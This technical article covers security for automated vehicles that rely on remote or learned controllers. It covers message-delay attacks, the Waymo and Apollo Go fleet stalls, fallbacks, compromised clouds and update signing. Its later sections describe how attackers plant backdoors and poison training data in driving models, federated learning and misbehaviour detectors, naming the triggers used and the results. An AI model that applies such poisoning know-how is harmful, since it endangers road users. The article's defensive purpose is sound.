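*Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (Gupta, Ard and colleagues, 2026) examined car following when messages from the car ahead arrive late. The Clemson University study used a full-size electric car and commercial vehicle radios. Its conventional controllers calculate the best acceleration from a model of the car's motion, but a learned controller would receive the same late data.

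The attacker in this study has broken into the network behind a roadside unit, a radio station that relays messages to vehicles, and floods the unit with data about vehicles that don't exist. The attacker cannot alter genuine messages or their timestamps, and sends no commands to the car. The unit keeps working, but genuine messages wait in its queues. On the real radio hardware, reasonably severe attacks caused delays of 100 to 2,000 milliseconds. Adding attacking clients or sending messages faster increased the delay much more than sending larger messages did, which suggests limiting how many connections and messages the unit accepts from each sender.

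For the driving tests, the researchers injected delays based on these measurements so that every controller faced the same conditions. The real car drove along a 230-metre test lane behind a car that existed only in a traffic simulator. Some runs included a third, simulated car. The researchers compared three controllers:

- The status-only controller received the leader's current position, speed and acceleration, and assumed that the acceleration would continue.
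- The plan-sharing controller also received the leader's planned motion for the next 16 seconds, as 32 points half a second apart.
- The delay-aware controller received the same plan, and used its timestamp to work out how old it was.

Each controller went through 13 attack scenarios with two cars and 13 with three. The percentages below compare each controller with its own performance without an attack.

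| Controller | Change in speed-tracking error | Change in typical gap (root mean square) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status only | −9.3% to +92.9% | −44.4% to −2.9% | Seven trials with two cars, seven with three |
| Plan sharing | +0.01% to +4.8% | −0.3% to +2.7% | None |
| Delay-aware | −14.8% to +1.3% | −21.9% to +0.03% | None |

The collisions occurred at delays above roughly one second. The leader was virtual, so a collision meant that the measured gap fell below the minimum, and the car then drove on.

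The trials are good evidence for sharing plans, but they show little extra benefit from the timestamps. The delay-aware controller's typical gap shrank by up to 21.9%, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as the more conservative controller. The simpler plan-sharing controller's typical gap hardly changed, and the smallest gaps of the two were similar. The delay-aware controller could also demand more accelerating and braking, with control effort rising by up to 109.4%, against 76.0% for plan sharing. The simpler version probably did so well because a 16-second plan includes braking long before it happens, so reading the plan two seconds out of step still gives some warning.

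Two features of the test affect how far the results apply. The leader was virtual, so the real car could not detect it with radar or lidar and depended entirely on the radio. A production car with its own radar should do better than the status-only controller did here. The leader also followed a prescribed speed profile, so its plans were presumably accurate, whereas plans in real traffic often would not be.

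### How a timestamp makes a late plan usable

Suppose the leader is travelling at 10 metres per second and sends a plan to hold that speed for one second, then brake at 3 metres per second squared. The message arrives two seconds late, by which time the leader has moved 18.5 metres and slowed to 7 metres per second.

A follower that treats the reported status as current places the leader 18.5 metres too far back and at the wrong speed. If it corrects for the message's age by assuming a steady speed, its position estimate of 20 metres is close, but its speed estimate is still wrong at 10 metres per second. A follower that has the plan can look up the entry for two seconds after the message was sent and get both values right.

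The delay-aware controller does this by skipping entries:

entries to skip = age of message ÷ interval between entries

The plan's entries are half a second apart, so when a message is two seconds old, the controller skips the first four. The remaining 28 entries cover about 14 seconds. Beyond the end of the plan, the controller assumes that the leader has stopped at its last planned position, which makes the follower hold back. The messages add only about 44 kilobits per second of traffic, since each is 272 bytes and the leader sends 20 a second.

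The method depends on synchronized clocks. The Clemson equipment got its time from GPS, so a false satellite signal could cause a clock error, and an error of one second would shift the plan by two entries. The published formula also ignores the sign of the time difference, so it would treat a message with a future timestamp as late, when the vehicle should reject it.

A timestamp cannot reveal a decision that the leader made after sending its plan. If a child runs into the road and the leader brakes hard, the last plan the follower received still shows the leader driving on. With a two-second delay at 50 km/h, the follower would travel 28 metres before it learned of the braking by radio, so it has to detect the braking with its own sensors. The method also fails if messages stop for longer than the plan covers, and it does not protect against a sender that deliberately transmits a false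 plan. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim that plan sharing guarantees safety.

A remote policy could use the same idea by returning a short series of timed commands instead of one. The car would then carry out the command meant for the current moment, but that command would still have been planned without the latest camera images.

### San Francisco: too many questions at once

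Robotaxis can stop in traffic when help from outside the car comes late, even without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped, some at intersections and others in the middle of them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but may occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The cars idled while they waited for answers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

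Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). One car can stop several times, so accounts that report more than 1,500 stalled cars may overstate the number. If all of these stops happened at dark signals, there was about one long stop for every four or five signals crossed. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

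The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Nobody outside the company knows how many were on duty that evening, but a calculation with invented workloads shows how quickly such a system can fall behind. If 70 operators each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,200 after 20 minutes. A new request then waits almost nine minutes. Even if arrivals drop to 100 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour.

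Lost connections may also have contributed. The outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the possibility that assistants did answer but the cars rejected their advice. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order in which assistants answer can matter as much as their speed.

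The cars could cross a junction whose traffic lights were out using their onboard systems, and they mostly did. They got stuck when they paused for a confirmation that the company could not supply fast enough. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader claim that the cloud failed.

### Wuhan: a fleet stops in traffic

Less is known about the Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a briefing the next morning, police blamed a suspected system failure and said that nobody had been injured. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites industry analysts who suspected that either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". The authorities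 have not confirmed either explanation.

The cause of Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan is less clear than its effects. The cars stopped where they were, some of them in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides, Tech Brew reported. Some passengers said the emergency buttons did not work, and one waited 30 minutes to reach customer service. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos appeared to show other vehicles running into stopped robotaxis. China then suspended permits for adding robotaxis to fleets or expanding to new cities, according to EVwire's *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage*.

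Whatever the fault was, many cars responded to it in the same way at about the same time. Even if each car is designed to stop safely on its own, a shared fault or an attacker that stops a hundred of them at once can block city streets.

### Set a limit on the age of data

Every function that uses outside data needs a timeout, an age beyond which the vehicle stops using them. For a fixed object, the limit follows from the distance formula:

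maximum age = tolerable position error ÷ speed

If a function can tolerate an error of 1 metre at 50 km/h, its data can be at most 72 milliseconds old. Whether a cloud service can meet such a limit helps determine which functions may depend on it. The delivery van, by contrast, could probably use a trip length that is five minutes old.

The vehicle has to calculate the age of the data behind each cloud reply from the moment of measurement. If it counts from the reply's arrival, it will treat the reply as fresh even when the image behind it spent two seconds in a queue. Each reply should therefore carry the timestamp of its source data, protected against tampering in transit. Checking only that the connection is alive is also not enough. During the Clemson attack, the roadside unit stayed responsive and messages kept arriving, but they arrived too late.

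An attacker who knows the timeout can delay every message to just below it. The vehicle must therefore be safe when all its data are as old as the timeout allows. Engineers should test it in that state, because tests at the average delay would miss this attack.

### Fall back on what the car already has

When data expire, the car needs to continue with its own sensors, computer and stored maps. The van can keep the last trip length and let the onboard rule run the engine. A car in a platoon can follow by radar at a longer gap. A robotaxi can treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as a four-way stop.

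Some fallbacks must be running before the connection fails. Suppose a following car starts to brake on radar only after its radio data have been missing for one second. If the car ahead brakes hard during that second, the follower travels up to 14 metres at 50 km/h before it responds. Radar braking should therefore work all the time, and the normal gap must be long enough for it to succeed without the radio. This sacrifices part of the benefit of driving close together, but otherwise anyone who can block the radio can cause a collision.

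An attacker could also interrupt the connection repeatedly to keep the car switching between modes. Requiring a steady run of fresh messages before the car resumes normal operation would prevent most of this switching. The fallback should then be safe to use for a whole trip, since an attack may last longer than an ordinary network fault.

### A minimal risk condition that needs no remote help

If the car cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. During an outage, it must find a place to stop and drive there without outside help. In San Francisco, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back in stages. That was sensible, but such an instruction only reaches cars that are still connected.

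Stopping is not enough for a car to reach a minimal risk condition, because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. Smith has argued for years that the standard definition needs a minimum requirement, and he cites the San Francisco jams as an example of why. In his view, a car that pauses in live traffic to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, should not count as having reached the condition. Similarly, UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes remote support as help with tactical decisions while the automated system continues to perform the entire driving task, so on that reading a request for help is no reason for the car to stop driving.

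Since April 2026, California has required makers to describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition, and how they come to a controlled stop if they cannot reach one. Makers must also report "immobilizations" and state whether several of their vehicles were immobilised at once. But the definition covers only cars that somebody must retrieve or drive away, according to the California State Assembly. A car that blocked a lane for ten minutes and then drove on after receiving advice would apparently not count, so many of the long stops in San Francisco might not have appeared in such reports.

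The UN's first regulation for fully driverless systems had a similar weakness, at least in draft. The regulation, which UN members adopted on 24 June 2026, requires makers to monitor and report on vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, the engineering standards body SAE had pointed out in its proposal, *ADS* (2026), that makers would not have to report a car that came to its final stop in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define such a place. An analyst should therefore ask an operator for a record of every stop in a live lane, including its duration, whether or not the rules require a report.

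### Limit simultaneous requests

The simplest way to avoid a backlog is to have the cars send fewer requests. After the outage, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. One message to the fleet can replace thousands of separate confirmations. But whoever controls the back end could also use such messages to change how the whole fleet drives, so each car should still check every junction itself.

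If a car's request gets no answer within a set time, the car should withdraw it and carry out a safe default, such as crossing in turn or pulling over. Otherwise, assistants spend time on questions that no longer matter while newer ones wait. Among the remaining requests, those from cars blocking a junction, a railway or an emergency vehicle should come before those from cars already parked at the kerb. When the backlog passes a set size, the operator should stop sending cars into the affected area.

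Servers need similar protection when a connection returns. If a thousand cars reconnect in the same second, they may overload a service that has just recovered. To spread the load, each car can wait a random time before each attempt, and wait longer after a failed one.

An operator must also assume that someone may cause the surge deliberately. In 2023, activists in California immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no computer access. Enough people doing this at once could occupy the remote assistants and delay help for the rest of the fleet. Capacity planning should therefore start from the number of cars that could request help at the same moment, because the average number of requests on a normal day is little help in predicting the size of a deliberate surge.

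## Consider a cloud, model or update that the attacker controls

A signature proves which key signed a message, but not who was using the key. If an intruder takes over the server that runs the delivery van's remote policy, the van receives a false trip length over an encrypted connection, on time and with a valid signature, so every check on the link passes. Researchers have already entered carmakers' back ends through ordinary login and permission flaws, so an analyst has to plan for this case.

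### Service, model, update channel and training data

An attacker could control the running service, the model file it loads, the channel that delivers updates, or the data used to train the next model.

| What the attacker controls | How long the effect lasts | Vehicles it reaches | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running service | Until the operator regains the server | Any that connect in that time, or only chosen ones | Replies differ from those of the released model |
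| Model file | Until the operator restores a clean copy | All that the model serves | The file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, differs from the recorded one |
| Update channel | Until each vehicle installs clean software | All that install the update | Vehicles report software that the release records don't contain |
| Training data from the fleet | Until the operator removes the data and retrains from a clean model | All that use the resulting model | Perhaps not at all until a trigger appears |

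To check the server's replies against the released model, the operator needs records that the intruder cannot rewrite, which rules out the server's own log. Each van could store the states it sent and the replies it received. The operator could then run a sample of those states through a clean copy of the model on a separate computer and compare the results with the stored replies. With only five possible actions, even one mismatch would be suspicious, but a small sample could miss an attack on one van during one trip.

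A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If the attacker altered the model before that, the hash will still match.

A van that spends two months in a depot keeps an altered update for that whole time, and the altered software might block the update meant to replace it.

An attacker can poison the training data without access to the operator's servers. Access to a few genuine vehicles, or to a contractor who labels recordings, may be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes attackers who falsify the rewards, observations or commands in training so that the policy learns harmful behaviour. For example, an attacker who hid the penalty for an empty battery could teach the van's policy to drain the battery.

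### A contest for control of the cloud

If an attacker may control the cloud, the vehicle has to decide whether to follow a command that looks valid. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) models this decision with two connected games.

The first game, called FlipIt, is a contest between an attacker and the cloud's operator. The attacker can pay a cost to take over the cloud, and the operator can pay a cost to take it back. The operator cannot see whether an attack has succeeded, so both act at regular intervals that they choose in advance. If the operator acts at least as often as the attacker, the attacker holds the cloud for this share of the time:

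p = attacks per year ÷ (2 × recoveries per year)

Suppose an attacker breaks in every 90 days and the operator rebuilds its servers from clean copies every 30 days. Each break-in lasts 15 days on average until the next rebuild, so p is 15/90, or about 17%. Reducing p to 1% would take a rebuild every 1.8 days. Both figures assume that each rebuild shuts the attacker out, which it won't do if the attacker has a stolen key that still works.

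How often each side acts depends on what control of the cloud is worth to it. Pawlick and colleagues calculate the frequencies at which neither side would gain by changing its own. Where control is cheaper for the operator, relative to its value, than for the attacker, those frequencies give:

p = ½ × (operator's cost ÷ operator's benefit) ÷ (attacker's cost ÷ attacker's benefit)

If an attack costs ten times as much as a recovery, relative to what each side gains, p is 5%.

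The second game determines those benefits. Whoever controls the cloud sends the vehicle a low-risk or high-risk command. The vehicle knows p but not who sent the command, and it either follows the command or uses its own controller. In the paper's steering example, a command is high-risk if its steering angle differs from the onboard controller's by more than a set threshold.

In the paper's example, low-risk commands are worth following even if they come from an attacker, but high-risk ones are worth following only if p is small. Once p is too large, the vehicle ignores high-risk commands, so both the operator and the attacker do better by sending low-risk ones. A cautious vehicle therefore limits what an attacker can do, even if it doesn't detect the attack. Caution doesn't necessarily make attacks rarer, because it reduces the benefit of control for both sides, and p falls only if the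 attacker loses proportionally more.

A solution must satisfy both games at once, meaning that the vehicle must base its decisions on the value of p that the contest produces. The paper calls this a Gestalt equilibrium. The paper's payoffs are invented for illustration, and its steering example includes equations of motion but does not test an attack. The model therefore helps in reasoning about the problem, but it cannot supply a value of p for a real service.

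### A simple rule for trusting a command

The vehicle's decision can be simplified to two numbers. Let g be the gain from trusting an honest cloud and l the loss from trusting a hostile one, both compared with using the onboard controller. The average benefit of trust is:

(1 − p) × g − p × l

This is positive only if:

p < g ÷ (g + l)

If the gain g is 1 and the loss l is 99, the vehicle should trust the cloud only if the probability of compromise is below 1%. If that probability were 17%, as in the earlier example, the vehicle should trust the cloud only if the loss were less than five times the gain.

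The main difficulty is estimating p. A limit of 1% allows an attacker less than four days of control a year. The Kia and Subaru reports show that serious flaws existed, but not how much of the time anyone exploited them. An operator's clean record is also weak evidence, because the rule concerns attacks that the operator would not notice. p can also change, for instance when someone publishes a flaw that the operator has not yet fixed.

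The rule also treats all commands alike, although some are much more suspicious than others. Suppose p is only 0.1%, an attacker would send a certain unusual command half the time, and an honest cloud would send it once in a thousand times. When that command arrives, the probability that the cloud is hostile is:

(0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 33%

A vehicle should therefore reject this command if l is 99 times g, even if it is right to trust the cloud in general. An attacker who understands this could send ordinary commands for months and wait for a moment when an ordinary-looking one would do great harm.

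The rule covers only one vehicle, and adding up the losses of individual vehicles could understate the harm from a hostile cloud that misleads a whole fleet at once.

It is usually easier to reduce the loss from a compromise, l, than to measure the probability of one, p. If onboard limits on what a command can do cut l from 99 to 4, the acceptable p rises from 1% to 20%.

### A rider who disappears from the forecast

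An attacker who poisons training data can give a model a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular object or event appears, then does what the attacker trained it to do.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in a video world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene in front of a car will develop. A second network uses the prediction to plan the car's path. Each training example had four camera frames as input and the next four as the correct prediction. In the poisoned examples, the researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the input frames and left the next four as recorded, without the rider, so the model learned to predict that such riders would vanish.

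Poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data, or roughly 1,400 of about 28,000 clips. When the rider was visible in all four input frames, the results were:

| Outcome | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all four predicted frames | 18.8% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continued when it should have yielded | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 86.2% |

The attack didn't touch the planning network or its training paths, so inspecting those would not have revealed it. Ordinary test scores didn't reveal it either, because on scenes without the rider, the poisoned model's average path error was 33.8, lower than the clean model's 37.2.

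Even the clean model lost the rider in almost a fifth of cases, so the driving system was unreliable without the attack. Shuai and colleagues tested one system with one trigger and measured planned paths without letting the car drive, so the figures are not collision rates. In the poisoned clips, a rider visible in one frame was gone in the next. A check for objects that vanish without leaving the view or passing behind something might find such clips, though Shuai and colleagues didn't test one.

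### Two overtaking cars as a trigger

A trigger can also be a pattern of movement. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car drove normally until two other cars overtook it at the same time, then swerved left. The assumed attacker was an outside contractor who labelled the recorded drives and could change the recorded actions and rewards, and who poisoned 10% of the data.

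On the easiest map, the poisoned policy completed all 100 test drives without the trigger and failed every drive with it. Testers would have a better chance of noticing the poisoning on the hardest map, where the poisoned policy failed 33% of drives without the trigger, compared with 18% for a clean policy.

At first, similar events such as a single overtaking car also triggered the swerve. The researchers therefore added examples in which the car saw a similar event and drove correctly. On the two harder maps, this reduced failures after similar events from 78–100% to 9–13%. A tester who tries variations on suspicious scenes would probably find the original version but could easily miss the refined one.

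Chen and colleagues also tried two defences during training. Smoothing the recorded movements reduced failures to between 21% and 31% when the hidden action was sudden braking, but every drive still failed when it was the left turn. The other defence, which limited the influence of unusual examples and added random noise, prevented no failures. The policy received a clean list of simulated measurements, so the result may not apply to a car that has to recognise an overtaking manoeuvre from camera images.

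How realistic such attacks are depends partly on how much of the training data the attacker must poison. A contractor who labels a large part of the data could poison 10% of the training set. An attacker who controls a few cars in a fleet of a million could not, unless the operator selects rare events for training and those cars supply most of them.

### Learning from a whole fleet

In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting changes. The server combines them into a new shared model and sends it back. This keeps recordings private, but it also prevents the operator from inspecting the data the model learned from.

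Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated 40 vehicles that trained a model to predict the car's path from an image. Four malicious vehicles added a trigger, a red square, to 30% of their images and changed the correct path for those images to a right turn. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked ten vehicles at random, so about 70% of rounds would include at least one attacker. That gives the attacker around 21 attempts, and one success is enough to put the trigger into every vehicle's model. If a defence had an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 66%.

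Under each of six defences, the red square raised the average path error by between 0.06 and 0.39, from a base of about 3. The increase was small partly because the false path differed from the true one only in the last five of its 17 points. A small average increase also doesn't rule out failures, since the defence with the smallest increase still produced models that visibly turned when the square appeared.

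*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects in simulated cars that learn to keep their distance on a motorway. When the server simply averaged the participants' changes to the model, two malicious participants out of ten reduced the share of collision-free test scenarios from 100% to between 8% and 15%. The study also tested ten existing methods of combining changes that are meant to resist outliers. With each method, the collision-free share fell below 15% under at least one of eight attacks.

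The paper's own method, SecApp, accepts changes that resemble those of more than half the participants, then compares them with the previous round. It kept the collision-free rate at 100% with up to 40% malicious participants, but failed when they were the majority. It also depends on a setting for how much the changes may vary between rounds. With this set to 10, SecApp withstood every attack, but at 0.1 the collision-free rate was below 25% under every attack.

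These attacks made the policy drive badly in general, and any operator that tests a policy before release would notice if it crashed in most scenarios. Hidden triggers are harder to catch, so a method that resists general sabotage may still be unsafe.

Outlier-resistant methods also need an honest majority, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges. Even in a large fleet, an attacker who can use a flaw in the back end to submit changes in other cars' names could outnumber the honest cars without breaking into any of them.

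Attackers can poison the detectors of false V2V messages too. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) changed 10% of the genuine messages in each compromised vehicle's training data to resemble extreme false ones, but kept the label "genuine". As more vehicles took part, the detector accepted more false messages of that kind, while its accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. Their defence, which finds and relabels such examples, kept the attack's success low. However, it runs on each vehicle's data before training, so an attacker who controls the vehicle's software could skip it.

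### Separate keys for making and choosing an update

Uptane is an open standard for securing software updates to vehicles. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems could either customise updates for each vehicle on demand or withstand a break-in, but not both. Customising updates on demand requires a signing key on a connected server, where an intruder can use it.

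Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository lists all approved software, and staff sign that list with offline keys. The Director repository sends each vehicle instructions on what to install and signs them automatically with an online key. An intruder who takes over the Director can choose among approved images, but cannot make a vehicle that checks both signatures install an unapproved one.

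Two exceptions matter for learned controllers. Uptane's *Best Practices* allow slow computers with little memory to do only partial verification, so an analyst should ask which checks the computer storing the policy performs. Under the same guidance, images customised for a single device would generally come from the Director, so a policy tuned to each car could lose the protection of the offline keys.

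An intruder at the Director could also send an old, genuine image with a known flaw. To prevent this rollback, the vehicle should remember the highest version it has installed and refuse anything lower. The operator may still need to withdraw a bad policy quickly, and can re-release the earlier policy under a higher version number. Vehicles also need a trustworthy clock. According to Uptane, a wrong time can stop them from receiving the latest updates.

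These measures protect an update only while it is being sent to the vehicle. A remote policy runs on a server and is never sent to the vehicle, so the server should check the model's signature each time it loads the file. Signatures don't protect against poisoned training data, because the staff who hold the offline keys will unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

### Checks before and during release

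To trace a poisoned model back to its source, the operator needs a record of how it was made: the exact data, who supplied and labelled them, the code, the settings and the earlier model from which training started. A second team can then repeat the training on separate computers. If the two models behave differently, someone may have altered the model or the code. Small differences are normal, because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so the team has to compare behaviour as well as files. Repeating the training won't expose poisoned data, because it will reproduce the trigger. In that case the record is mainly useful later, when the operator learns that a supplier was malicious and has to find every model trained on its data.

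Before release, the operator can give the new policy and the old one the same recorded states and examine every case in which their actions differ. This comparison will not reveal a trigger that both policies contain. For the delivery van, the operator can also test ten values for each of the seven inputs. That makes 10 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can run through a small network quickly, though a trigger that needs a very precise value could still fall between the tested points. Camera images cannot be searched this way, so testers have to add objects and manoeuvres to recorded scenes and look for unexplained changes in the policy's actions.

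Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *Poster*, propose a similar comparison for federated world models. The server would apply each vehicle's changes to a test copy of the model, use it to predict how a set of secret scenes will develop, and compare the predictions with those of a trusted model. It would then test the combined model, in case several vehicles had split an attack into harmless-looking parts. The proposal has no experimental results yet. It conflicts with privacy methods that hide each vehicle's changes from the server, and it might reject changes from uncompromised vehicles that have seen something rare.

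Staged release limits the damage from faults that get past these tests. Suppose a new policy fails once in 10,000 trips, and the operator first gives it to 1,000 vans while the others keep the old policy. At three trips a day, the 1,000 vans make 21,000 trips in a week, and the chance of at least one failure is about 88%. For a remote policy, the operator can do the same by sending only some vans' requests to the new model. Staged release works much less well against a hidden trigger, because the attacker can wait until the whole fleet has the new policy before creating the event that sets it off.

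## Rate the risks and decide which functions may depend on the cloud

A carmaker cannot protect every function equally well, so it has to decide which attacks matter most and which functions should not depend on a remote computer. Carmakers usually prepare for these decisions with a threat analysis and risk assessment, a procedure that the international standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out for road vehicles.

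### From an asset to a risk value

The procedure starts with assets, which are things that cause harm if they lose a security property. For the delivery van, one asset is the trip length that the server sends, which needs integrity. A damage scenario describes the harm, such as the van stranding its driver with an empty battery. A threat scenario gives the cause, here a falsified trip length. An attack path lists the attacker's steps, such as logging in to the operator's command service with a stolen password and sending the false value.

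The analyst then rates impact and feasibility. Impact runs from negligible through moderate and major to severe, and covers safety, money, operation and privacy. Feasibility describes how easily an attacker could complete the path, which is different from how often anyone will try. One method in the standard adds up points for five kinds of effort:

| Effort | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
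| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built types 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A matrix turns the two ratings into a risk value. Each organisation may define its own, and this one is typical:

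| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, the maker chooses a treatment for each risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it, share it through insurance or contracts, or accept it. Moving a function from the server into the vehicle avoids some risks. Insurance can pay for wasted fuel but is a poor way to treat the risk of a collision.

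### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires of back ends and links

In the European Union and other places that apply it, carmakers must also comply with UN Regulation No. 155, which entered into force in January 2021, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires the carmaker to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management processes, valid for up to three years, and to get a separate approval for each vehicle type. Neither requires the use of ISO/SAE 21434, which the regulation mentions only in a footnote as an example of what assessors should know.

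The maker's risk assessment must cover the vehicle's interactions with external systems, so a remote policy is within its scope even though the server is not part of the car. An annex lists threats that the maker has to consider, with mitigations that it has to apply where they are relevant. Several of these mitigations leave a gap for a vehicle that acts on remote decisions:

| Threat in the annex | Listed mitigation | Gap for a remote policy |
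|---|---|---|
| Staff or outsiders misuse a back-end server | Controls against insiders and unauthorised access | What the vehicle accepts if those controls fail |
| An attack stops a back-end service | Security controls, and recovery measures where the service is critical | What the vehicle does until the service recovers |
| Forged or malicious messages, including ones of a kind the maker normally sends | The vehicle verifies authenticity and integrity | False commands from the genuine server |
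| Replayed messages | The same verification | Old genuine messages, unless the vehicle also checks their age |
| Flooding or blocking of messages | Detection of the attack and recovery from it | Messages that arrive, but late |

Where a listed mitigation is not sufficient, the maker must add another appropriate one, so an analyst can ask how the maker closed each gap. For some kinds of falsified data, the annex suggests comparing information from different sources, which is also useful for remote commands. The annex has no entry for learned models or poisoned training data. The general duty to consider any other relevant risk would cover them, but a team that works only from the list could miss them.

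Type approval is weaker evidence about the server than about the car. The authority must test a vehicle to verify that the maker has implemented its documented measures, but the regulation does not expressly require a test of the back end. The authority also tests only a sample of the measures, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. If the maker wrongly rates a risk as low, the authority is less likely to test the measures against it.

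The maker has to keep its risk assessment current, monitor for attacks, and confirm at least once a year that its mitigations still work. These duties last until no vehicle of the type is in operation. If a function depends on a server, the maker could have to maintain the server's defences for decades or withdraw the function.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists changes proposed in early 2026, including provisions for vehicles built in stages by several companies and for vehicles converted after approval. It also lists a request for guidance on compliance after production ends, which matters for cloud functions. The UN's June 2026 regulation for driverless systems does not replace the requirements of Regulation No. 155, which covers passenger and goods vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, whether or not a person drives them.

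### Three functions side by side

The same attack can have very different results depending on whether the cloud sets the delivery van's trip length remotely, advises a vehicle to change lanes, or steers an ordinary car on a public road.

Finding a faulty permission check in the back end's command service might take an expert (6 points) a month (4) and require restricted knowledge of the interface (3). Unlimited access over the internet and an ordinary computer add no points, so the total is 13 and feasibility is high. Blocking the radio link needs less skill, but the attacker must be near the vehicle and have a transmitter. A week's work (1), proficiency (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4) total 12 points, so feasibility is also high.

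| | Energy setting | Lane-change advice | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a false command | Wasted fuel or an empty battery | Car enters an occupied lane | Car leaves its lane or hits someone |
| Impact | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| Risk without an onboard check | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk with a simple onboard check | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Result of a blocked link | Van keeps its old setting | Car waits, perhaps in traffic | Car loses its driver |
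| Impact | Negligible | Moderate | Severe |
| Risk from the blocked link | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A limit on accepted trip lengths lowers the impact for the van, because the worst value it would still accept wastes only a little fuel. The lane-change check lowers the feasibility of the attack instead. If the car changes lanes only when its own sensors show a free lane, the attacker has to wait for a moment when those sensors miss an approaching vehicle. That changes the window of opportunity from unlimited to difficult and raises the total from 13 to 23 points, which makes feasibility low, though the impact is still severe.

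No equally simple check works for steering. A car at 120 km/h whose heading is wrong by 3 degrees moves sideways by 1.7 metres every second, so a limit on the steering angle would still allow commands that take it out of its lane. To check steering commands, the car would need to recognise the lane and the surrounding traffic by itself. That would require much of an onboard driving system, so the remote one would need another justification.

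### Fleet reach and the limits of the scale

The standard's impact categories describe harm to road users, and a basic rating is the same whether the attack reaches one car or a hundred thousand. Expected harm is not the same:

expected harm per year = attacks per year × vehicles reached × harm per vehicle

If people with transmitters disrupt 100 cars a year, one at a time, and a back-end attack reaches 50,000 cars once every ten years, the back-end attack affects more cars on average, at 5,000 a year.

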